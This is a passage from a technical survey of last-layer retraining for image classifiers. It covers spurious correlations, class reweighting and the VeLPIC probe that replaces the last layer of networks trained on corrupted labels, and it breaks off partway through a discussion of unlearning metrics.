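Automatic feature reweighting still uses some group labels to choose γ and λ, but very few may be enough. On Waterbirds, five group-labelled images gave nearly the full improvement. Deep feature reweighting with the same five images did worse than the original network.

Other variants choose the retraining examples differently. LaBonte and colleagues compared the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and requested labels only where the two disagreed most. With as few as 20 new labels, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 83.9 percent. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) used the network's loss to select balanced groups and did better than deep feature reweighting when the spurious correlation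 was very strong.

### Why retraining helps

The "free lunch" was puzzling because the held-out 5 percent had the same imbalance as the rest of the data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the hidden states of all the training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. On Waterbirds, the landbird average would mostly reflect landbirds on land, and the last layer would learn to separate averages that mixed bird and background. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so retraining on them by gradient descent might lead towards the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Theory links that classifier to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

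The evidence did not support this explanation. To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_A Σ_R⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A describes the spread of hidden states within classes, Σ_R describes the spread between class averages, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that exists even when the ordinary one does not. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. The exact calculation would have needed up to 425 gibibytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, which took less than 4 mebibytes.

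NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. However, the measured ResNet-50 vectors had 100,352 entries, 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer receives. They appear to come from just before the network averages over positions in the image, and the averaged vectors might behave differently.

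The maximum-margin part of the explanation was no better supported. The correlation between a group's smallest margin in the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. Retraining also approached the maximum-margin classifier too slowly to reach it in ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler idea, that retraining helps when the held-out data have a better balance of groups than the training data. They varied the ratio of small-group to large-group examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the ordinarily trained networks. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced.

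Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was also positively correlated with worst-group accuracy after retraining. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.80 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. The direct comparison of better- and worse-balanced held-out sets is stronger evidence that balance causes the improvement, because a high correlation alone would not show this.

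On the standard datasets without any balancing, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy or left it about the same. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the "free lunch" to a weak comparison. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can badly damage ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer avoids that damage because the hidden states stay fixed. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues attribute it to the better-balanced held-out images, but that does not obviously explain the result when only the training set was split.

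By this account, automatic feature reweighting works because its weights give small groups more influence. The account also suggests that methods without full group labels probably cannot outperform retraining that uses them. But worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best.

### Is the last layer enough?

In one experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, retraining the last layer increased an ImageNet network's reliance on shape much less than training the whole network did, although their paper's title calls last-layer retraining "sufficient". On images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the original network followed shape 21.4 percent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural texture raised this to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4 percent.

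Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, confirmed the improvement on Waterbirds and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did.

| Group | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
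|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

Le and colleagues report accuracy for the group that was worst before retraining, which rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy as defined above rose only to 77.7 percent.

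No real examples of malignant images with patches existed, so the researchers pasted patches in. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, although a real one should have pushed the network towards answering "benign". After retraining, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on those without, in both classes. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the balanced data had introduced a new misleading cue.

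Le and colleagues base their main objection on individual coordinates of the hidden state. Some coordinates responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and retraining set the weights of many patch coordinates to zero. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present, and retraining kept some of these. Le and colleagues caution that their maps of what each coordinate responds to may be inaccurate, and that one skin dataset is not enough to draw a general conclusion.

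Retraining the last layer can work even when each coordinate mixes the right feature with the misleading one. For example, if one coordinate equals a + s and another equals a − s, where a is the right feature and s the misleading one, their sum is 2a, which does not depend on s. Retraining is insufficient only when no weighted sum of the coordinates separates the two features well enough, or when there is too little held-out data to find one that does.

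In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) took images that combined a digit with an object, replaced one part at a time, and measured how much the network's output changed. The object, which determined the label, accounted for 69.9 percent of the change in the original network and 81.6 percent after deep feature reweighting. In a network trained without the spurious correlation, it accounted for 95.6 percent.

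Chew and Wang attribute much of the remaining difference to global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions in the image. A map that responds to the digit at the top and the object at the bottom becomes a single number that mixes the two. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained it together with the last layer, the object's share rose to 95.2 percent.

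The results of deep feature reweighting also depend on pretraining. In Chew and Wang's main experiments, which started from random weights, it raised accuracy on the small Waterbirds groups only from 67.4 to 73.3 percent. Their own method reached 74.6 percent, which suggests that weak features were a bigger problem than pooling on this dataset. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that earlier work had reached about 88 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by fitting only a new last layer to a network pretrained on ImageNet. Much of the early success of deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds may therefore have come from the pretrained features.

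Hameed and colleagues tried adding features from every layer, in case the network had discarded something useful before the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.6 percent on CelebA but fell from 92.8 to 90.9 percent on Waterbirds. Most of the features the method selected still came from the later layers.

Retraining also leaves the misleading cue in the hidden state. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the improvement to a large drop in the weight on misleading features relative to the right ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that a linear probe can decode the cue just as well afterwards, so replacing W later could bring the old behaviour back.

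### How much weight a rare class needs

A common rule for unbalanced data is to weight the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes, for example by 4 if the other class is four times as large. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when retraining examples are scarce. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, and let δ = d/n be the number of hidden-state coordinates divided by the number of retraining examples. With two classes, the weight that makes their error rates equal is

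ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio, and the second corrects for limited data. At π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. The formula applies only when δ is smaller than 2π, because beyond that point no finite weight makes the two error rates equal. In this analysis, weighting is also better than discarding examples from the larger class, because discarding shrinks an already small dataset.

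The derivation assumes that each class's hidden states follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and that the fitting minimises squared error. Real hidden states have many nearly unused coordinates, so Stromberg and colleagues replaced d with the number of directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variance. That number was three for a CelebA task and two for telling airplanes from trucks. With 20 retraining examples from CelebA, the formula raised the weight on the rare class from about 3.8 to 5.3, which gave a much lower error on the worse-performing class. They tested the formula only for balancing classes, not for balancing groups such as waterbirds on land.

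Changing only the last layer can have a large effect, such as the rise from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. But retraining it this way requires labelled examples kept out of the original training, balanced or weighted so that the misleading cue loses its advantage. Most of the methods also use at least a few group labels to choose their settings. Ketha and Ramaswamy's 2026 method replaces the last layer without held-out data, computing the new weights from the original training labels, some of which are wrong.

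## March 2026: Replacing the last-layer weights with a probe's vectors

Ketha and Ramaswamy prove in their March 2026 paper that MASC's score is quadratic in the hidden state, so MASC cannot be used to supply the new weights. They instead built a similar probe that is linear and wrote its vectors into the last layer.

### Why MASC does not fit into a last layer

MASC chooses the class whose subspace gives the longest projection of the hidden state h. Let p₁, …, p_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of class c. The projection onto that subspace is

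h_c = (h·p₁)p₁ + … + (h·p_k)p_k

Because these vectors are perpendicular and have length one, its squared length is

‖h_c‖² = (h·p₁)² + … + (h·p_k)²

MASC thus ranks the classes by a quadratic function of h.

A quadratic score can sometimes give the same answers as a linear one, but in some cases no last layer can reproduce MASC's answers. Suppose class A's subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates and class B's is the line along the third. For the hidden states (5, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 4), the sums of squares are 25 for A and 16 for B, so MASC chooses A both times. At their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5, 4), A gets 12.5 and B still gets 16, so MASC chooses B. A linear layer's logits at the midpoint are the averages of its logits at the two ends, so if A has the higher logit at both ends, it also has the higher logit at the midpoint, whatever W and b are.

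### How VeLPIC works

The replacement is the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier, or VeLPIC. It represents each class by a single unit vector:

1. Run the training images through the network, record the hidden states at one layer, and group them by training label, wrong labels included.
2. Add the negative of every hidden state to its group, as in MASC.
3. Apply principal component analysis to each group and keep only the top component, a unit vector p_c.
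4. Average the projections p_c·h over the group's original hidden states. If the average is negative, set v_c = −p_c. Otherwise, set v_c = p_c.
5. For a new input, choose the class with the largest projection v_c·h.

After step 2 each group has an average of zero, so the top component is the unit vector p that maximises

Σᵢ (p·hᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the hidden states in the group. In matrix terms, it is the top eigenvector of Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ.

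For example, suppose two training images have the label 1 and hidden states (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2). Both hidden states have a projection of 5 on the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), so the sum of squares in that direction is 50. In the perpendicular direction the projections are 1 and −1, so the sum of squares is 2. The top component therefore lies along (0.8, 0.6).

Principal component analysis finds a line, and software may return either of the two unit vectors on it. The choice doesn't affect MASC, because squaring removes the sign, but it does affect VeLPIC. If the software returned (−0.8, −0.6), both training images would have a projection of −5 on their own class vector, and class 1 would get a low score for the inputs that resemble it. Step 4 prevents this by reversing the vector when the average projection is negative.

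The class vector often points in nearly the same direction as the average of the group's hidden states, and in this example the two directions are identical. They differ when the hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, because a direction with a large spread also adds to the sum of squares.

At the last hidden state of the MLPs and CNNs, VeLPIC is the same classifier as MASC with one direction per class. These networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer, so neither h nor the matrix Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ has negative entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, such a matrix has a top eigenvector without negative entries. Every projection v_c·h is then zero or positive, so squaring the projections would not change their order. This argument, which Ketha and Ramaswamy do not make, implies that any difference between VeLPIC and the full version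 of MASC at this layer comes from the additional directions that MASC keeps.

### How far wrong labels can turn a class vector

Wrong labels put other classes' hidden states into a group and can turn its vector away from the direction that clean labels would give. The same eigenvector can help to find those wrong labels, as Kim, Ko and colleagues (2021) showed in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They scored each training example by its squared projection on its group's vector, treated the well-aligned examples as correctly labelled, and trained on those. Their analysis of how wrong labels affect the eigenvector also applies to VeLPIC, although they did not use the vectors as a last layer.

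The analysis covers a group that mixes two classes. Let v be the direction of the correctly labelled examples, w the direction of the wrongly labelled ones, θ the angle between v and w, and τ the number of wrong labels divided by the number of right ones. With enough examples to make random error negligible, the angle φ between the group's eigenvector and v satisfies

sin φ ≤ 3τ cos θ / (1 − τ(sin θ + 3 cos θ))

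as long as the denominator is positive. With one wrong label for every four right ones and an angle of 80 degrees between the classes, the eigenvector is at most about 12 degrees off. If the classes are at right angles, the bound is zero.

At a corruption degree of 80 percent with ten classes, 72 percent of the labels in a group are wrong and 28 percent are right, so τ is about 2.6. The denominator is then negative even at right angles, and the formula gives no guarantee. The ten-class case may still be more favourable than this suggests, because each of the nine other classes supplies only about 8 percent of the group. The effects of random labels also cancel here, as they do in class averages, but only approximately, because the top eigenvector of a mixture of groups is not simply the average of the groups' top eigenvectors.

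### Writing the vectors into the network

The edit replaces the whole last layer. With K classes, the new weights and biases are

W_new = [v₁ v₂ … v_K]ᵀ, b_new = 0

where the class vectors come from the last hidden state. The new logit for class c is v_c·h, which is VeLPIC's score for that class, so the network now gives the same answer as VeLPIC for every input. The biases must be zero because VeLPIC's scores contain no constants, and the old biases could change which score is largest. The new rows all have length one, so no class can win merely because its row is longer, as "dog" did in the first example of a last layer.

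To make the edit, an engineer runs the training set through the network once and finds one top component per class. The edit needs no clean labels to choose a layer, unlike the relabelling experiment in Ketha and Ramaswamy's earlier paper. However, the engineer still needs clean labels to check whether the edit has improved a particular network.

Writing class vectors directly into a last layer is an older idea. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) describes *weight imprinting*, which adds a new class to a trained network by copying the hidden state of a single example into a new row of W. Hidden states and rows both have length one, so a hidden state can serve as a row. With several examples, the new row is the average of their hidden states, rescaled to length one. Ketha and Ramaswamy instead overwrite the rows for classes the network already has, using labels, some of which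 are wrong.

One vector may be too few for a class whose hidden states point in several directions. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) finds that imprinting works better with up to 20 vectors per class, which a clustering algorithm picks out from the examples. The class's score is then the largest of its vectors' scores. A network's last layer could likewise have 20 rows per class, but the network would need an extra step after that layer to take the largest score for each class.

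Ketha and Ramaswamy describe VeLPIC as the development that made the transfer possible, since nobody knows whether MASC alone would allow it. But other probes from their earlier paper would also fit. The nearest-class-mean probe chooses the class whose average hidden state m_c is closest to h, and the squared distance is

‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2m_c·h + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest average belongs to the class with the largest m_c·h − ‖m_c‖²/2. A last layer with rows m_c and biases −‖m_c‖²/2 would therefore give the same answers as that probe. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis also have scores of the form Wh + b, and VeLPIC adds a particular choice of the rows of W.

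### A worked example

This example uses a network with two classes and a last hidden state of two numbers. The old rows of W are (0.2, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.4), the new rows are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and all biases are zero.

| Last hidden state | Old logits | Old answer | New logits | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.4 and 1.6 | Class 2 | 2.2 and 2.0 | Class 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 and 1.4 | Class 1 | 2.0 and 2.2 | Class 2 |
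| (5, 4) | 5.0 and 4.6 | Class 1 | 6.4 and 6.2 | Class 1 |

For the first input, the new logits are 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The edit doesn't affect the hidden states because it changes only the last layer.

The formula for the new weights does not include these inputs' true labels. If the first input belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2, the edit has corrected two errors. If both belong to class 1, it has corrected one error and introduced another, so accuracy on the pair is unchanged. If the first belongs to class 2 and the second to class 1, it has introduced two errors.

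The old layer chose class 1 whenever the second coordinate was more than two-thirds of the first. The new layer chooses class 1 whenever the first coordinate is larger than the second. Among hidden states with positive coordinates, only those between these two boundaries, such as (5, 4), keep their old answer. This example shows that editing two short rows can affect nearly every input, though real edits may change fewer answers.

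### What happened to test accuracy

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested the edit on seven of the eight network-dataset pairings from their earlier paper, leaving out AlexNet on CIFAR-100. They used the same corruption degrees, from 0 to 100 percent, and the same three training runs per setting.

They saved copies of each network before training, at every second epoch up to the 20th, and then at every fifth epoch (every tenth for AlexNet). For each copy, they computed the class vectors from the corrupted training set, replaced the last layer, and compared the edited network's accuracy with the unedited copy's on test images with true labels. They did not train the edited networks further in this experiment, so any change in accuracy came from the new last layer.

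In most cases, the edit immediately and substantially raised test accuracy at every epoch tested in the later part of training. The main exception was ResNet-18, which the edit often made worse, especially at lower corruption degrees. Ketha and Ramaswamy present these results as curves, without a table, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

The edited networks matched VeLPIC's accuracy at the last hidden state. The algebra requires this match, so it confirms only that the replacement was carried out correctly. The experimental finding is that VeLPIC's vectors, computed from corrupted labels, often classify new images better than the last layer trained on the same labels and hidden states.

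The gains come late in training because a probe usually becomes more accurate than the network only after the network's early peak in accuracy. The edit therefore recovers accuracy the network has lost, and an edited network that is much more accurate than the fully trained one may still be no better than a copy saved at the peak.

### How the three probes compare

Ketha and Ramaswamy compared VeLPIC with MASC and with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, at many layers of the same networks. The probes differ in what they compute and in how they use the training labels:

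| Probe | Score for class c | Use of the training labels | Fits into a last layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASC | (h·p₁)² + … + (h·p_k)² | Forms groups, then keeps directions covering 99% of each group's variance | No |
| VeLPIC | v_c·h | Forms groups, then keeps each group's top direction | Yes, with zero biases |
| Logistic regression | w_c·h + b_c | Chooses weights and biases that predict the labels | Yes |

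VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, and at many layers its accuracy levelled off well above MASC's after the early peak. This advantage was most common at high corruption degrees. VeLPIC should have done much worse if MASC's success depended on its quadratic score, so much of the hidden generalisation in these networks is linearly decodable.

MASC was better in a substantial number of other cases, including the early layers of the CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the later layers of both MLPs, and the first two layers measured in ResNet-18. For the MLPs, the edit may therefore miss some accuracy that MASC could recover from the same late layers. The results are more favourable to the edit for the CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. MASC did well only at that network's early layers, which a last-layer edit cannot use, but VeLPIC reached comparable accuracy at later layers.

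Layer size may explain part of the pattern, but it cannot explain all of it. MASC tended to do best, and VeLPIC to fall behind it, at the layers with the most coordinates. The clearest case is the first two layers of ResNet-18, which have 16,384 coordinates each. But in the CNN trained on CIFAR-10, VeLPIC beat MASC at the largest layer measured, which has 1,024 coordinates.

To test how much the probes' accuracy depends on training, Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied both probes to networks with random, untrained weights, using the best layer each time. At lower corruption degrees, both probes did better on the trained networks for every pairing. At higher ones, MASC did better on the untrained network in four cases: AlexNet at 60 and 80 percent corruption, and both MLPs at 80 percent. These included the MLP on MNIST, where MASC had given one of its most impressive results on the trained network.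 VeLPIC did better on the untrained network only for AlexNet at 80 percent, so its results are more consistent evidence that training left something useful in the hidden states.

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. In preliminary tests on the CNNs and ResNet-18, it did not significantly change how VeLPIC's accuracy developed.

For the third probe, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted logistic regression to each layer's hidden states for 20 epochs, using the corrupted labels. Late in training and at high corruption degrees, VeLPIC almost always did better than logistic regression. It also did better at most layers when corruption was low, though ResNet-18 at 20 percent was a notable exception. The results were more mixed between MASC and logistic regression. In the MLPs, AlexNet and the CNN trained on CIFAR-10, logistic regression did better at the early layers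 and MASC at the later ones. The reverse was true in ResNet-18 and the other two CNNs.

### Why logistic regression may do worse

VeLPIC and logistic regression are both linear and use the same hidden states and labels, so the difference in their performance must come from how they choose their weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that logistic regression does worse because it tries to predict the corrupted labels, which can lead it to get the true ones wrong. They describe MASC and VeLPIC, which use the labels only to form groups, as having "an unsupervised flavor", and say that their explanation needs further investigation.

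The idea is plausible because a memorised network's last layer is itself a linear classifier on h, and by the end of training it gives the corrupted label for nearly every training image. Some choice of weights therefore fits the wrong labels almost perfectly, and logistic regression is a method for finding such weights. In most of the networks, logistic regression's accuracy at one or two layers rose and fell with the network's own, including the decline after the early peak.

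An older experiment provides exact figures for a similar contrast. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 after switching a share of the labels to other classes. They then fitted linear discriminant analysis to the last hidden states with the same noisy labels. Its score for class c is

μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

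where μ_c is the average hidden state for label c, Σ describes the spread within classes, and β_c is the share of examples with that label. The score has the form Wh + b, but Lee and colleagues kept it as a separate classifier and left the network's weights alone.

They also tried a more robust version. For each label, it searches for a tightly clustered subset containing slightly more than half of the examples and computes the averages and spread from that subset alone. Correctly labelled examples tend to cluster together, so this should remove many of the wrong ones. Test accuracies were:

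| Network | Wrong labels (%) | Network's own output (%) | Linear classifier, all examples (%) | Linear classifier, clustered subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 20 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| DenseNet | 40 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| DenseNet | 60 | 55.4 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| ResNet | 20 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| ResNet | 40 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| ResNet | 60 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.9 |

With clean labels, all three accuracies were within about 0.1 points of each other for each network. Lee and colleagues' theoretical argument for the clustered subset assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but that version also helped when 60 percent were wrong. The results are consistent with the conjecture, since a classifier built from group statistics was more accurate than a last layer trained to predict the same labels. They are not a direct test of it, because the classifier was compared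 with the network's original output rather than with a logistic regression fitted afterwards.

Other theoretical results cover two classes whose labels flip at random with equal probability. Long and Servedio (2010) proved that, for any nonzero rate of flips, logistic regression and similar methods can do no better than guessing, even on data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly before the flips. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) showed that a classifier based on class averages avoids this problem, because random flips shrink its scores without changing their signs.

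In one of their tests, they drew 800 training examples from a dataset of the kind Long and Servedio had used and flipped 40 percent of the labels. A support vector machine, which also fits a linear boundary by minimising a convex loss on the labels, had an average error of 42 percent over 125 trials. The averaging classifier made no errors. Averaging can be less accurate when the labels are good, however. On one real dataset with clean labels, its error was 19 percent, against 5 percent for the support vector machine. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, its error was still 19 percent, while the support vector machine's rose to 21 percent. VeLPIC's lead over logistic regression was likewise most consistent at high degrees of corruption.

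The theory is inconclusive for networks that have memorised wrong labels, because their hidden states can depend on those labels. VeLPIC's vectors are also principal directions rather than exact averages.

Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty on the squared size of the weights makes logistic regression point in almost the same direction as the averaging classifier, which gives a way to test the conjecture. If fitting the wrong labels too closely harms the logistic regression probe, its accuracy on true labels should improve as the penalty grows, and much of VeLPIC's lead should disappear. The comparison in the March 2026 paper used a single training recipe for logistic regression, so it does not show how much of that lead would remain.

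## What the replacement guarantees and where it fails

Suppose a linear probe on the last hidden state computes the scores Vh + c and chooses the class with the largest one. To transfer it, an engineer sets W = V and b = c. The edited network then gives the probe's answer for every input:

1. The edit leaves every earlier layer alone, so an input x produces the same last hidden state h as before.
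2. The new logits are Wh + b = Vh + c. These are the probe's scores, so the largest logit belongs to the class the probe chooses.

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even for images unlike any in the training set. The network reproduces the probe's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Because all the scores match, the network's second- and third-ranked classes are also the same as the probe's.

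Ketha and Ramaswamy state this result for VeLPIC, where c = 0, but it holds for any linear probe on this layer. Many fitting programs standardise each coordinate of h by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the resulting probe weights need converting before they are copied. For example, if a coordinate h₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the probe gives it a weight of 3, its contribution is 3(h₁ − 10)/2 = 1.5h₁ − 15, so the weight to copy is 1.5 and −15 is added to the bias.

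A yes-or-no probe may have only one score, v·h + c, and predict "yes" when it is positive. In a network with two outputs, this probe becomes a row v with bias c for "yes" and a row of zeros with bias 0 for "no". The nearest-class-mean probe in Ketha and Ramaswamy's earlier experiments ranked classes by the cosine of the angle between h and each class average m_c. It becomes the rows m_c/‖m_c‖ with no biases. The cosine also divides every score by ‖h‖, but this can be left out because it doesn't change their order.

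The probe and the edited network must also receive the same h. For example, if an engineer records the hidden states with dropout on and then runs the network with dropout off, the probe and the network can give different answers.

### Accuracy and confidence

On any set of inputs, the edited network is exactly as accurate as the probe at the last hidden state. The change in accuracy is therefore the probe's accuracy minus the original network's, and it can be negative. The proof doesn't use the true labels, so the edited network would reproduce a probe with random rows as exactly as a good one. Anyone with a labelled test set can run the probe on it to find the edited network's accuracy on that set before changing any weights.

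The probabilities are less meaningful than the answers. Multiplying every row and every bias by the same positive number α multiplies all the logits by α. This keeps their order, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same, but it changes the softmax probabilities. In the worked example of the edit, one input had new logits of 2.2 and 2.0, which give probabilities of 55 and 45 percent. With α = 10, the logits are 22 and 20, and the probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. With α = 100, the larger probability is practically 100 percent.

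VeLPIC's vectors have length one, so the edited network's confidence partly depends on that convention. The gap between two logits is (v_a − v_b)·h, which is at most ‖v_a − v_b‖‖h‖. Heavy label corruption tends to pull the class vectors towards each other, which narrows the gaps, so an edited network could be accurate but have low confidence. With ten classes, a winning logit that is 0.5 above nine equal rivals gets a probability of about 15 percent.

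This matters when software uses the probabilities, for instance to send every image whose top probability is below 90 percent to a human reviewer. In a language model that samples its tokens, α would also change how varied the text is. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, chooses α so that the probabilities fit held-out, correctly labelled examples. Ketha and Ramaswamy measured accuracy but did not report how well the edited networks' probabilities matched their error rates.

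### ResNet-18 and the earlier layers

The last layer can use only the information in the last hidden state, h. If two images have the same h, every possible W gives them the same answer, even if their hidden states differed at an earlier layer.

This limit explains why the edit often made ResNet-18 worse, especially at low corruption degrees. None of the three probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy tried was more accurate than the network's own output at the later layers, so the edit had nothing better to transfer. MASC did find better answers in this network, but mostly at the two earliest layers:

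| Corruption degree | Network's accuracy (%) | MASC at its best layer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.4 | 67.1 | −0.3 |
| 40% | 51.5 | 62.0 | +10.5 |
| 60% | 34.5 | 57.7 | +23.2 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 43.9 | +23.9 |

The early layers have 16,384 coordinates, while the last hidden state has 512. A method for moving MASC's answers from the early layers to the output would add more than 20 points at high corruption.

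The network probably didn't learn these answers and then fail to use them, though. MASC's accuracy at the first layer hardly changed during training. At the higher corruption degrees, MASC on some early layers of the untrained network was already more accurate than the network's own output was at any point in training. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from applying a good classifier to lightly processed images, and transferring it would be more like adding a second classifier than repairing the network's own.

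A linear method would also lose part of the gain, as VeLPIC did at these two layers. At high corruption, logistic regression did even worse than VeLPIC. Ketha and Ramaswamy leave open whether some other linear probe could do better.

Earlier layers can be better when training labels are wrong, and also when the test data comes from a different distribution than the training data. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), classifiers on earlier layers often did better than classifiers on the last hidden state after such a shift. In many cases, an earlier-layer classifier fitted without any data from the new distribution did almost as well as a last layer retrained on a few examples from it.

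An engineer could use such a layer by deleting everything after it and attaching a linear probe there. The two-line proof would apply to the shortened network. But this changes the network's design and discards whatever the later layers do well. Nobody has yet shown how to edit weights so that an early probe's answers pass through the later layers to the output, and Ketha and Ramaswamy list this as an open question.

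### Networks trained on clean labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the last layer of networks trained on clean labels. They plot the resulting accuracies but do not describe them or give exact numbers, so the size of any harm or benefit is uncertain.

Some of these networks have little room for improvement. With clean labels, the CNN scored 99.15 percent on MNIST, so a perfect probe could add only 0.85 points. The MLP scored 97.87 percent on MNIST, and the CNN scored 90.74 percent on Fashion-MNIST. If VeLPIC's advantage comes from not fitting wrong labels, it should also shrink when all the labels are correct, as it did for the linear classifier of Lee and colleagues.

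Ketha and Ramaswamy's earlier paper reports that, on networks trained with clean labels, MASC's test accuracy at the later layers was similar to or better than the network's, except in ResNet-18. This is only indirect evidence about the edit, but it suggests that ResNet-18's later layers suit this kind of probe badly even without label noise, and that memorisation is not the whole cause of the failure.

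In a related experiment, MASC was built from corrupted labels but applied to networks trained on clean labels. Its test accuracy often approached or exceeded the network's own, for example in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These networks had not trained on the corrupted labels, so the random label errors should largely cancel.

### Accuracy on the training labels

The edit also undoes much of the memorisation. Ketha and Ramaswamy compared some of the edited networks' answers with the corrupted training labels. In one set of these comparisons, at every corruption degree below 100 percent, accuracy levelled off near the share of training labels that were true:

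1 − p + p/K

With ten classes, the share of training labels that are still correct is 82, 64, 46 and 28 percent at corruption degrees of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. If the edited network gave the true label for every training image, its accuracy on the corrupted labels would fall from nearly 100 percent to 28 percent at 80 percent corruption, so a fall that large doesn't necessarily mean the edit damaged the network.

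Other patterns of answers would produce the same total. Let q be the share of wrong labels, a the edited network's accuracy on correctly labelled images, and r the rate at which it repeats the wrong label on the others. Its accuracy on the corrupted labels is

(1 − q)a + qr

With q = 72 percent, a perfect network (a = 100 percent, r = 0) scores 28 percent, but so does a network with a = 80 percent and r = 7.8 percent. A score of 28 percent is therefore consistent with the edit having removed the memorised answers from the output, but only the separate values of a and r could confirm it.

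An engineer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can use the formula to check the edit quickly without clean labels. If accuracy on the training labels stays near 100 percent after the edit, the new last layer is still reproducing the wrong labels. It may still classify new images better than the original network did. In many of the networks in Ketha and Ramaswamy's earlier paper, MASC at the later layers had close to perfect accuracy on the corrupted training labels and was also more accurate than the network on the test set.

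### What remains in the hidden states

The edited network may no longer output the memorised labels, but its hidden states h still contain them. The old last layer could recover nearly all of them from h, and the edit does not change h. Anyone who kept the old weights can restore the original network exactly, and the corrupted training set is enough to fit a similar layer again.

Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a network, shows that a last-layer change can be misleading. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) made a ResNet-18 appear to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained only the final linear layer, teaching it to copy the original network's outputs with that class removed.

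The procedure took 6.2 seconds, while the five established methods it was compared with took about 30 to 60 times as long. The network completely stopped predicting the unwanted class. The procedure also ranked first of the six methods on a test of whether someone can tell from a network's outputs that an image was in its training data, and second on how closely the outputs matched those of a network retrained from scratch without the class. The hidden states were still identical to the original ones.

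To look beneath the outputs, Jeon and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's hidden states carry about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Call this amount I. They then compared three networks:

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

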